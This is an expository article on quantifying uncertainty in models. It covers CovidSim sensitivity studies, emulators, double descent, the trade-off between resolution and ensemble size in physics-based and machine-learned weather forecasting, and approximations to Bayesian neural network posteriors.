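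In *Decision Support Modeling*, Doherty and Moore (2019) defend detailed groundwater models. A detailed model can include more of what geologists know about a site and also represent what they don't know, for example through runs with many possible arrangements of sand and clay. A simple model needs a safety margin instead. If the margin is too narrow, the modeller may rule out a disaster that could happen, and if it is too wide, the modeller cannot rule out anything. Doherty and Moore also accept that a detailed model that is too slow to run many times needs the same sort of safety margin and is no more useful than a simple one.

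Puy and colleagues reject the slogan "simple is beautiful" in favour of "model responsibly". They recommend detail for exploring what a theory implies, since a thorough exploration can uncover unexpected behaviour, but they object to detail whose uncertainty nobody has examined. Some detail also has hardly any effect. They report that the irrigation parts of many global water models, despite their many equations, behave much like a linear regression on the irrigated area.

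Their evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in their paper's title. Added detail tends to widen the range of a model's output when the new inputs are uncertain, interact with the old ones and are not constrained by data. In the irrigation and epidemic examples, much of that uncertainty was probably already there but hidden because a choice was held fixed.

### CovidSim

CovidSim is an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London that the UK government relied on partly to plan its COVID-19 response in March and April 2020. It represents individual people who meet at home, school, university and work. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, counted 940 inputs and varied 19 of them in their final study.

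Edeling and colleagues chose the 19 inputs in stages. Many of the 940 inputs, including many vaccination settings, were not used in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from CovidSim's developers, they picked 60 of the others, grouped them into interventions, disease and geography, and tested them in exploratory rounds. The final study included every input that their sampling method had singled out at least once. Each of the 19 was equally likely to take any value within a range based on data or expert opinion, such as 3 to 6 days between infection and becoming infectious.

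Researchers ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both, the government closes schools and imposes social distancing when weekly intensive-care admissions rise above one threshold, and lifts these measures when admissions fall below another.

| | Stricter control | Looser control |
|---|---|---|
| People infected by each case at the start | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly admissions that start / end the measures | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
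| Average relative uncertainty of inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average relative uncertainty of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Variance from inputs acting separately | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Variance from the three most important inputs alone | about 50% | about 67% |

With stricter control, Imperial's original report predicted 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few combinations of inputs led to five or six times as many. The original settings may have been optimistic. For example, they assumed that infected people isolated after one day, whereas the study varied this delay from half a day to three and a half days. With looser control, a single run with the original settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible settings reached that number in less than 200.

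These results only partly fit Puy and colleagues' account. CovidSim magnified the uncertainty in its inputs two- to threefold, but interactions between inputs explained at most about a fifth of the variance. In an epidemic, a small change in one input can compound over many rounds of infection, so the output can vary widely even if the inputs hardly interact.

The wider range still did not match reality well. Deaths in the UK were higher than the stricter scenario predicted, and in both scenarios the epidemic started too slowly. CovidSim also did not explicitly represent infections in hospitals and care homes, and changing the values of the 19 inputs could not add them. The original report's main message was that the country would need several measures at once. Edeling and colleagues point out that it was not meant to forecast deaths in the coming months.

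### Screening and emulators

Screening means using a modest number of runs to find the inputs that matter, then holding the rest constant. A common method starts from several random points and changes one input at a time from each. With ten starting points and 900 inputs, it takes 9,010 runs, about a hundredth of the number in the table above.

Fixing the remaining inputs removes their share of the variance, which can be large if many of them each contribute a little. Screening can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. In the model y = x₁x₂, varying x₁ has no effect when x₂ is 0. Because CovidSim's exploratory rounds sorted inputs into groups, they could have missed an input that matters only together with one from another group. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) varied four parameters of an epidemic model in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous given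 the current state*, and they call the variation they found a lower bound because other parameters were uncertain too.

To build an emulator, a modeller runs the slow simulation at selected settings and fits a fast statistical model to the results. Fitting a polynomial with squares and pairwise products takes at least 6 runs for 2 inputs, 210 for 19 and 406,351 for 900, so modellers usually screen the inputs or assume that most of them have simple effects.

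Edeling and colleagues used a polynomial emulator of CovidSim, refining it only where needed. A full grid with three values for each of 19 inputs would have taken 1.16 billion runs. Their method started from a single central point and tried refinements for different inputs and combinations of inputs. At each step, it compared CovidSim with the polynomial at the new points and kept the refinement where the two disagreed most. They acknowledge that even this method could not have handled all 940 inputs.

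Any difference between the emulator and the simulation adds error. For instance, an emulator without the product x₁x₂ would estimate a variance of 2 instead of 3 in the earlier example. Modellers can measure this error with simulation runs they did not use for fitting and add it to the stated uncertainty. As with other fast substitutes, the error may be larger in extreme cases.

Even a perfect emulator would reproduce the simulation's mistakes. *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* therefore also accounts for measurement error and for the discrepancy between the simulation and the real system. CovidSim left out care homes, which is one such discrepancy, and only comparison with real deaths could show how much it mattered.

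### Models that can be checked against data

The ecologist Robert O'Neill, one of Mankin's co-authors, conjectured that a model's total error has two parts. As *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) describes it, a model that is too simple makes systematic errors because it misses important features, while one that is too complex accumulates errors from its many estimated parameters, so the best model lies somewhere in between. *A short comment on statistical versus mathematical modelling* (Saltelli, 2019) recommends hanging a poster of the two error curves in every office where people build models.

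Puy and colleagues measure only the spread of a model's output, which is the part of its error that tends to grow with complexity. If adding a process raises the standard deviation from 2 to 3 but removes a systematic error of 4, the typical error falls from about 4.5 to 3. They limit their claim to models without suitable data for training or validation, where nobody can measure the systematic error.

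With data, modellers can measure the total directly. *Spatial Model Selection and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) fitted several models of wound healing to all but the last measurement and compared their predictions with that measurement. The favoured model still had very uncertain parameters. Many combinations of parameter values can fit the same data and give similar predictions, so uncertain parameters do not always mean uncertain output.

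Such a check can also show that a simpler model works better. Google Flu Trends estimated doctor visits for flu from 50 million search queries. According to The Conversation, it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, and its engineers responded by making it more complex. Between 2011 and 2013 it overestimated visits, sometimes by more than 50%. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer got better results using only the previous week's visits.

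Machine learning has its own version of O'Neill's conjecture, the bias-variance trade-off:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the systematic error that remains after averaging over many training sets. Variance here measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another, whereas Puy and colleagues measure how much it changes across values that experts consider plausible. In the traditional account, bias falls and variance rises as a model gains parameters, so total error follows a U-shaped curve.

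*Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) limits the U shape to typical "under-parameterized" models, which have too few parameters to fit every training example exactly. Modern neural networks often have more than enough parameters to do this. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises to a peak around the point where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again as the model grows.

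Linear regression shows how the variance can fall again. Suppose there are 100 observations, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the noise has a variance of 1. If several sets of parameters fit the data exactly, the regression uses the set with the smallest sum of squared parameters.

| Parameters | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
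| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 parameters, there is little choice in how to fit the data, and the fit has to follow the noise even if that takes huge parameter values. With 1,000, there are countless exact fits, and the one with the smallest parameter values spreads the noise thinly over many parameters. This fit is also strongly biased, because on average it captures only a tenth of the true relationship. The total error therefore falls again only if the extra parameters help represent the true relationship, or if training favours good solutions for some other reason, as it often does in neural networks.

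Puy and colleagues advise modellers to track uncertainty at every upgrade and look for a "stopping point" beyond which more detail no longer helps. That is sensible for a simulation that nobody can test. But in this regression, the variance is about 90 times lower at 1,000 parameters than at 90, and someone who tracked only variance and stopped at 90 would miss the drop. They would also need data held back from training to learn whether the larger model predicts better.

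## Resolution and ensemble size in weather and climate forecasting

Weather forecasters can compare their models with observations every day, so they can measure whether extra computing improves forecasts more when it is used for finer resolution or for more runs. They need many runs because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small errors in the estimate of today's weather grow quickly, and the estimate is little help in forecasting more than about two weeks ahead.

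The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore runs an ensemble. According to its user guide page *Medium Range Ensemble*, the ensemble has 50 members with slightly altered starting states and physics, plus one unaltered control. Each member covers the globe with a grid spacing of 9 kilometres and 137 vertical levels. The ensemble runs twice a day and forecasts 15 days ahead. If a storm reaches Hamburg on Friday in 15 of 50 members, its forecast probability is 30%.

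### What a finer grid costs

Halving the horizontal grid spacing quadruples the number of columns of air. It also requires about twice as many time steps, because the calculation becomes unreliable if weather crosses too many grid cells in one step. Each run therefore takes about eight times as much computing, so the computing that would run 50 ensemble members at the original spacing can run only about 6 at the finer one.

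| Grid spacing | Members on the same budget | Chance that no member shows an event with a true probability of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km | 3,200 | practically 0 |
| 18 km | 400 | 2% |
| 9 km | 50 | 61% |
| 4.5 km | 6 | 94% |

Doubling the number of vertical levels as well would double the computation again. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) adds that a finer grid needs more ensemble members, because it captures smaller circulations that can develop in more ways. Actual computing time also differs from what the simple rule predicts, because processors spend more time exchanging data and writing results to storage.

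### What more members buy

Forecasters commonly score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average distance of the members from the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

The second average covers all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 °C and the actual temperature is 21 °C. The score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78, where lower is better. Three identical forecasts of 20 °C would score 1, and forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 °C would score 2.56, so the CRPS penalises both too little spread and too much.

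A well-calibrated ensemble of M members has an expected CRPS 1 + 1/M times that of an infinitely large ensemble. The score is therefore 2% above this limit with 50 members and 17% above it with six. If a centre halved its grid spacing on a fixed budget and had to go from 50 members to six, the finer grid would need to lower the infinite-ensemble score by about 13% to match the original forecast's CRPS.

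The same pattern shows up in short-range rain forecasts. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) tested a machine-learned model with different ensemble sizes. Going from 4 to 8 members lowered the mean squared error by 7.6, from 327.3 to 319.7. The next three doublings lowered it by 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0.

Tests at ECMWF have directly compared using computing power for a finer grid with using it for more ensemble members. In *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts* (2018), 50 members at 18 kilometres needed about as much computing as 200 at 29 kilometres. Going from 50 members to 200 improves the expected CRPS by only 1.5%, so even a small advantage from the finer grid could cancel it out. A centre can also run a mix of fine and coarse members. *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* (2022) reports that for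 temperature, a roughly equal mix predicted best, provided the ensemble was large enough.

*Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (2025) compared ECMWF's 50 members at 9 kilometres with 100 members at 36 kilometres and concluded that resolution matters more than ensemble size. By the rule above, however, the 9-kilometre ensemble used 32 times as much computing, enough to run 3,200 members at 36 kilometres. Those extra members would hardly have changed the result for ordinary winds, because going from 100 members to 3,200 improves the CRPS by less than 1%, but they could matter a great deal for a gale with a probability of 1 in 500.

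The main reason to run more than about 50 ensemble members is to forecast rare events. A Californian research centre chose 200 for its regional model to better represent the extremes that atmospheric rivers bring (*CW3E's West-WRF 200-member Ensemble*, 2024). Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that can cause floods on the US west coast.

Extra ensemble members do not help if the grid is too coarse to produce the event being forecast. ECMWF uses a separate ensemble to estimate the uncertainty in its forecasts' starting states. When it recently refined that ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 kilometres, it found that the ensemble's tropical cyclones became deeper. Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions* that the finer grid sharpened small weather features but also exposed a problem in how ECMWF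 built the starting states of its forecasts. ECMWF also warns that fine grids can create or amplify spurious small features.

### Climate models

A typical global climate model has a grid spacing of around 100 kilometres. Thunderstorms are far smaller than that, so the model estimates their combined effect with simplified formulas whose parameters are uncertain. With a spacing of a few kilometres, a model can compute large storms directly. Advocates of very fine climate models argue that computing storms directly removes an error shared by all coarse runs, which adding more runs cannot reduce.

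Refining CESM's grid from 110 kilometres to 3.4 kilometres takes five halvings, which multiply the computing by about 33,000. Simulating a single century would then take roughly 450 million processor-hours, more than a thousand times the larger computing budget that Helgeson and colleagues considered.

Large ensembles help separate the effects of emissions from natural variability. Two runs with the same emissions and almost identical starting states can have different regional rainfall trends for decades, so one run cannot show how much of a trend is due to emissions. A single run also contains few extremes. A 30-year run has only a 26% chance of including a once-in-a-century flood, while fifty such runs include about 15 on average. Even a grid spacing of a few kilometres leaves out cloud droplets and small eddies, so modellers still have to vary the parameters that represent them.

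Someone designing a flood barrier needs a model detailed enough to simulate the flood and enough runs to estimate how often it occurs. Until computers are powerful enough for both, a sensible compromise is to run a coarse model many times and use a few high-resolution runs to estimate its error, as Aretz and colleagues did for Greenland.

### How a neural network produces an ensemble

A machine-learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather data, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction in which ECMWF combined old observations with a physics-based model. The network takes recent states of the atmosphere, predicts the next one, and uses that prediction as input for the following step.

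A network trained to make a single forecast with the smallest average error tends to blur its predictions. When a storm could go either north or south, the forecast that minimizes average error is a weak storm in between. An ensemble requires a network that produces one realistic possibility at a time.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes how it starts each 12-hour step with random noise and turns the noise into a weather map over several passes, guided by the two previous states. Running the model again with different noise produces another ensemble member.

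ECMWF's AIFS ensemble needs only one pass per step. The noise enters inside a network of 229 million parameters, and ECMWF trains it by producing two members, a and b, from the same start and comparing them with the actual weather, y. With the usual correction for small ensembles, the CRPS of two members is

½ × (|a − y| + |b − y|) − ½ × |a − b|

This is zero if y lies between a and b. Otherwise, it is the distance from y to the nearer member. The network cannot get a good score just by scattering its members widely, because a and b often land on the same side of y, and more scatter then tends to put the nearer one further from y. On average, the score is best when the members vary as much as the real weather does.

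WeatherNext 2, GenCast's successor, works in a similar way. For each step of each ensemble member, it draws 32 random numbers that influence the whole network and, through it, 87 million output values. The training score is calculated separately for each place, but Alet and colleagues think the shared noise helps the network produce weather patterns that are consistent across the map. However, *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) shows faint hexagons in individual rain forecasts from the next version, and sudden jumps in temperature every six hours.

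| System | Grid spacing | Members | Separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 9 km | 51 | none |
| GenCast | 25 km | 50 | 1 |
| AIFS ensemble | 31 km | 51 | 1 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25 km | 64 | 4 |
| WeatherNext 3 | 10 km at the surface, 25 km above | 64 | 2 |

The learned models are coarser in the vertical too. They predict the upper atmosphere at 13 or 14 levels, compared with ECMWF's 137.

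### Cost and skill

WeatherNext 2 produces a 15-day ensemble member in just under a minute on one specialised AI chip, about eight times as fast as GenCast. Alet and colleagues found that its CRPS was better than GenCast's for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast time they tested, by 6.5% on average. GenCast was the first learned model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

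The AIFS ensemble went into operation on 1 July 2025 alongside the physics-based one, and ECMWF (2025) reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. A second version followed on 12 May 2026. Rasp and colleagues compared that version with WeatherNext 3 over six weeks in July and August 2026 and found WeatherNext 3 about 10% better for the upper atmosphere in the first week of the forecast.

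At weather stations left out of its training data, WeatherNext 3 had a temperature CRPS up to 40% lower than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Part of that lead comes from training on data from other stations. Forecasters have long used station data to correct physics-based forecasts after the run, but the ECMWF forecasts in this comparison had only a simple adjustment for altitude.

Hurricane forecasts provide a more independent test. Up to 10 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had produced the season's most accurate track forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, as Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted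 the western Florida Panhandle, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. These results concern the most likely track, which a model can predict accurately even if its uncertainty estimates are wrong.

Learned ensembles can also forecast further ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week on. Its grid spacing is about 1 degree, or roughly 100 kilometres. Much of the skill at this range comes from events that happen only a few times a year, so ECMWF tested the model on five whole years of data kept out of training.

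### Ensembles with thousands of members

Mahesh (2024) points out in *Huge Ensembles Part I* that physics-based centres lack the computing resources to run ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 members. The project used a network with 1.1 billion parameters and a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees, or about 25 kilometres. It generated 7,424 forecasts for each of the 92 days of summer 2023, about 683,000 in all (*Huge Ensembles Part II*, 2024). With that many members, an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears about seven times per start date, while an ensemble of 50 would miss it 95% of the time. The huge ensemble included heat extremes that smaller ensembles had missed and gave narrower confidence intervals for extreme temperatures.

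Without thousands of ensemble members, statisticians can estimate extremes using extreme value theory, fitting a curve to the highest values in a small sample and extrapolating. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) compared this method with a huge machine-learning ensemble. On 30% of the world's land, the huge ensemble produced heat beyond the range extrapolated from smaller physics-based ensembles.

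The paper presents this as evidence that very large ensembles describe the worst cases better. They may, but the comparison changed both the model and the number of members. Fitting the same curve to 50 members of the learned ensemble would separate the two effects. Some of the hottest forecasts may also be physically impossible. Mahesh found that the network's extreme forecasts were reliable and that its members kept a realistic amount of fine detail, which makes gross errors less likely. But a single observed summer, that of 2023, cannot confirm a probability of 1 in 7,000 at any one place.

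### What the spread leaves out

All ensemble members from one trained network share its weights, so their spread does not include uncertainty about those weights. That uncertainty can be considerable. One training run for WeatherNext 2 produced a network whose forecasts were sometimes unstable, and Alet and colleagues had to replace it. WeatherNext 2 represents this uncertainty by drawing its members equally from four networks that started training from different random weights, though four is a small sample of the networks that the same data could have produced.

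Spread can also be too small because a network learns how widely to scatter its members from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. WeatherNext 3 counteracts this with "epistemic dropout", which switches off random parts of the network. In training, it switches off the same parts for both members, so the network cannot use the switching to improve its score. In a real forecast, it switches off different parts for each member, which adds spread that the network has not learned to compensate for.

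Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle. Learned models start from ECMWF's physics-based estimate of the current weather, and in May 2026 ECMWF changed how it makes that estimate. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the first AIFS version's temperature errors rose by up to 20% in tests with the new starting states, even though the atmosphere itself had not changed. ECMWF largely fixed the problem by training the second version on some of the new data, but training on a CRPS averaged over past weather does not specifically reward a network for widening its spread when its inputs are unfamiliar.

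Extremes within the record are less of a concern. WeatherNext 2's forecasts were as useful for decisions as GenCast's for temperatures above the 99.99th percentile, and more useful for winds. Forecasts of heavy rain remain largely untested. Rasp and colleagues assessed WeatherNext 3's rain probabilities only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, because there were too few heavier cases for a reliable result, so their test does not show whether its flood probabilities are calibrated.

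A warmer climate poses a bigger problem for projections than for forecasts. A 15-day forecast starts from today's atmosphere, which already includes the warming so far, and developers can retrain the model every year. A projection for 2080 has neither advantage. The laws of motion and heat in a physics-based model will still hold then, but the parameters fitted to past data may not. A purely learned model relies only on patterns from the past, and no observations exist yet to check the coverage of its intervals in that future climate.

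### From running to training

Learned models need so little computing per ensemble member that the old choice between 50 members and 6 hardly applies to a model like WeatherNext 2. Most of the computing now goes into training, which took about 490 chip-days for each of the model's four networks. With roughly the same amount of computing as that training used, Google could produce 2.8 million members, enough for four 64-member forecasts a day for 30 years.

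Finer grids are bringing back some of the old trade-off between resolution and ensemble size. A WeatherNext 3 member takes 6.3 minutes on four chips, or about 25 chip-minutes, compared with less than one chip-minute for WeatherNext 2. The finer grid explains only part of the increase, because the network is also larger and predicts more variables. Google could run about 1,600 members of WeatherNext 2 with the computing that 64 members of WeatherNext 3 require. An ensemble of 7,424 members would take one chip about five days with WeatherNext 2 and 130 days with WeatherNext 3.

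Training also involves a trade-off between the size and number of networks. Each WeatherNext 3 network took about five times as many chip-days to train as a WeatherNext 2 network, although the chips were of different generations. Google trained two networks instead of four, and cost is a likely reason. The larger networks forecast cyclones slightly better on average, but their ensemble members agreed too closely on the storms' strength and size, more so than WeatherNext 2's. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger networks overfitted the cyclone data.

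The computing figures also leave out the physics-based models that learned models still depend on. ECMWF (2026) calls its physics-based estimate of the current weather "critical" to learned forecasts, which use it for training and as a starting point. Some newer models forecast from observations alone, but ECMWF does not yet consider them proven in daily operation.

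## Putting a probability distribution on a neural network's weights

The four networks in WeatherNext 2 cover only a few of the weight settings that would fit the same weather records. A Bayesian neural network is meant to cover all of them by using a posterior distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each.

### The posterior and the averaged prediction

Write w for the full list of weights, D for the training data, x for a new input and y for a possible output. The posterior is

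p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The prior, p(w), is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. The term p(D | w) is the probability of the training data under a network with weights w, and p(D) is the average of that probability over the prior. Dividing by p(D) makes the posterior total 1. The prediction is then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here p(y | x, w) is the output of one network, such as 80% for "cat". The integral averages the outputs of every possible network, weighting each by its posterior probability.

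Algebra can solve both equations for a straight line, but not for a network that passes its inputs through many nonlinear steps. Using a grid of weight values is also infeasible. Even the smallest image classifier in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) has 392 weights, so a grid with ten values for each would require 10^392 evaluations.

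Random draws work for a simulation with 900 inputs because modellers specify the distribution they draw from. Nobody can draw directly from the posterior distribution of a network's weights, and draws from the prior almost never fit the data. For example, if the data narrow each of 392 weights to a tenth of its prior range, a random draw from the prior has a chance of about 1 in 10^392 of falling within all the narrowed ranges.

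One could instead approximate the posterior with a normal distribution, which requires a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix describing how each pair of weights varies together. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the matrix has 4.9 × 10^19 entries. It is symmetric, so only about half of its entries need to be stored, but at four bytes each they still take up about 98 exabytes, or 98 billion gigabytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for the weights. Every practical method therefore simplifies the matrix drastically or avoids it.

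### Why an error bar on one weight may mean little

In a network with one input x and two hidden units, each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

| | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1 | 3 |
| Second unit | −1 | −1 |

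The output is 6 when x is 2, and −2 when x is −2. Swapping the two rows changes the weights but not the function, so the posterior gives both orders the same probability. Even if the data determined everything except the order, the first unit's outgoing weight would be 3 or −1 with equal probability, or 1 ± 2 (mean ± standard deviation). Its incoming weight would be 0 ± 1. These error bars would be wide even though the function was known exactly. A network built from the average weights would output 0 for every x, because its incoming weights would be 0.

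Laurent and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units 10,000 times. The main peak in the distribution of its output weights appeared twice, as mirror images, because swapping the two units does not change the network's output. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and 64 in about 10^89. Because the units can be reordered, a given weight has the same distribution for every unit in a layer, so its error bar cannot be used to tell an important unit from an idle one.

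Rescaling has a similar effect. Doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. A prior that favours small weights gives the highest probability to one scale. For the first unit above, both weights would be 1.73, and their squares would add up to 6 instead of 10. But when Laurent and colleagues trained small networks with a penalty on large weights, none of the networks reached that scale. In some networks, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) points out that sampling wastes computing time on all these equivalent solutions.

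Laurent and colleagues also compared 1,000 independently trained image classifiers, each with about 11 million weights, and found no sign that any two had learned nearly the same function. The posterior would therefore still be complicated even without the duplicates.

As with the wound-healing models, a prediction can be precise even when the weights are uncertain. Suppose the farmer's slope of 1.3 were the product of two weights. The harvests determine the product with a standard error of 0.19, but they fit weights of 1 and 1.3 exactly as well as weights of 2 and 0.65. The forecast depends only on the product, so it makes more sense to judge an approximate posterior by its predictions than by its error bars on individual weights.

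### Where large-sample theory fails

Statisticians often rely on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which says that with enough data the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting parameters. Its covariance is

Σ = I⁻¹ / n

where n is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their true values. As *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as much data halves the error bars. The choice of prior eventually stops mattering.

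The theorem requires the Fisher information matrix to have an inverse. If the farmer's slope is the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other does not change the fit. The information in that direction is zero, so the matrix has no inverse, and no number of extra plots will determine the two weights separately. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) concludes that neural networks cannot meet all of the theorem's conditions. According to *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023), the posterior in models of this kind is not normal even with a very large amount of data.

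The problem is worse when weights outnumber observations. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Near a trained solution, each image provides information about at most nine directions in the space of weights, because the ten class probabilities must add up to 1. Together, the images provide information about at most 450,000 directions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11.2 million weights, so the Fisher information is zero in at least 96% of directions, and mainly the prior limits how far the weights can move in them.

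*Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (2013) covers models that gain parameters as the data grow, but its covariance is still the inverse of an information matrix. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large-Scale Deep Networks via Post-StoNet Modeling* (Sun and Liang, 2025) proves that if most of a network's connections are zero, training can recover its true weights, but only up to reordering, sign changes and rescaling.

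### A separate bell curve for each weight

Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with an independent bell curve for each weight. In each training step, the computer draws a value for every weight from its current curve, checks how well the resulting network fits a batch of data, and adjusts the centres and widths to increase

average fit to the data − distance of the curves from the prior

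Gillis and Trappenberg note that this doubles the number of values to learn. For 7 billion weights, that means 56 gigabytes instead of 28.

The method leaves out all correlations between weights. If the true posterior gives two weights a standard deviation of 1 each and a correlation of −0.9, the best independent distributions have a standard deviation of only 0.44 each.

| Quantity | True standard deviation | With independent curves |
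|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two weights | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Difference between them | 1.95 | 0.62 |

A prediction that depends on the sum would look too uncertain, and one that depends on the difference would look far too certain. The usual training objective also penalises a curve heavily for covering weights that fit badly but only lightly for missing others that fit well, so the result tends to describe the weights around a single solution.

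*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) replaces that objective with one that matches the slopes of the log posterior. Kim applied the method to an image model with 305 million weights, centring the prior on already trained weights. A training step took 0.43 seconds, compared with 0.30 for the usual variational method and 0.20 for ordinary training. The method used 2.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 6.9 for the usual method and 2.1 for ordinary training.

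On four image collections and two networks, Kim's method had a lower calibration error than standard variational inference, dropout, Laplace and a simple sampling method in all eight comparisons. Kim gives no calibration error for the ordinarily trained networks, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the bell curves improved calibration over ordinary training.

### Curvature around one solution

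The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and measures how quickly the log posterior falls as the weights move away from their trained values. If changing one weight by d lowers the log posterior by 50d², the approximation is a bell curve with a variance of 1/100, and so a standard deviation of 0.1. With many weights, the covariance is the inverse of the matrix of curvatures.

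Laplace's approximation assumes that the posterior is close to normal around one solution. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) describes the theorem as the claim that this approximation becomes correct with enough data. Where the theorem fails, the approximation loses its usual justification. The full version also needs the 98-exabyte matrix, so researchers simplify it in one of two ways.

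The factored version treats layers as independent and describes the covariance within each layer as a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its full covariance would take 563 terabytes to store, but the two factors take only 67 megabytes, the same as the weights. The factored version cannot represent any pattern of covariance within a layer that does not split into an input part and an output part.

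The last-layer version treats all earlier layers as known exactly, so it cannot represent uncertainty about the features they extract. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* adds that the network learned those features from the same data, which the classical theorem does not cover. With 4,096 inputs and ten classes, the last layer has 40,960 weights and a covariance of 3.4 gigabytes. A language model that chooses among 100,000 word pieces would need 336 petabytes for the same matrix, so it would have to factor the last layer too. Sun and Liang also start from the last hidden layer, but they fit a small second network to held-out data and calculate prediction intervals from that.

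Calculating the curvature requires the training data, which outsiders usually lack for large language models. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, tested the effect of substituting other text. They trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts, then estimated its curvature from posts on one subject at a time. When they used only posts about computing, the estimated uncertainty for such posts was too low relative to that for posts from the "talk" groups, by a factor of almost seven. The model had trained on both, so the bias came from the choice of substitute data.

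### Dropout and the training path

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, and was originally used to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout continues the switching after training. The user runs the same input perhaps 50 times with different units switched off and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. The method requires training the network only once and almost no extra storage, but the network must have been trained with dropout, which rules out the language models that Grünefeld and colleagues tested.

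In effect, the method assumes a posterior in which each unit is either present with its learned weights or absent. If a unit contributes 2 to the output and has a 10% chance of being switched off, the standard deviation of its contribution is 0.67 (after the usual rescaling to keep the average at 2). If the developer collects ten times as much data and the learned contribution is still 2, the standard deviation is still 0.67. A fixed dropout rate can therefore determine much of the spread regardless of the amount of data.

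Averaging along the training path starts when ordinary training has nearly finished. The computer keeps training with fairly large steps, saves the weights at intervals, and fits a normal distribution to the saved copies. A common version, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), keeps a variance for each weight and about 20 recent copies to represent the main correlations between weights. The method needs little more computation than ordinary training, but it assumes that the training path covers roughly the same region as the posterior.

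The step size partly determines how far the weights move during training. *Know What You Don't Flow* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the variance of the weights late in training as proportional to the learning rate, which controls the step size. Halving the learning rate would then halve the variance, even though the data would be no more informative.

### A comparison with 1,000 trained networks

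Laurent and colleagues compared these approximations with 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, each trained independently to sort photographs into 100 classes. They drew 100 sets of weights from each approximation and measured how far their distribution was from that of the trained copies. They applied each method around a single solution and then around ten.

| Method | Distance, one solution | Distance, ten solutions | Calibration error, one solution | Calibration error, ten solutions |
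|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 4.5 | 0.7 | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| Laplace | 5.7 | 0.6 | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Training path (SWAG) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Mean-field | 9.0 | 6.1 | 21.8% | 1.3% |

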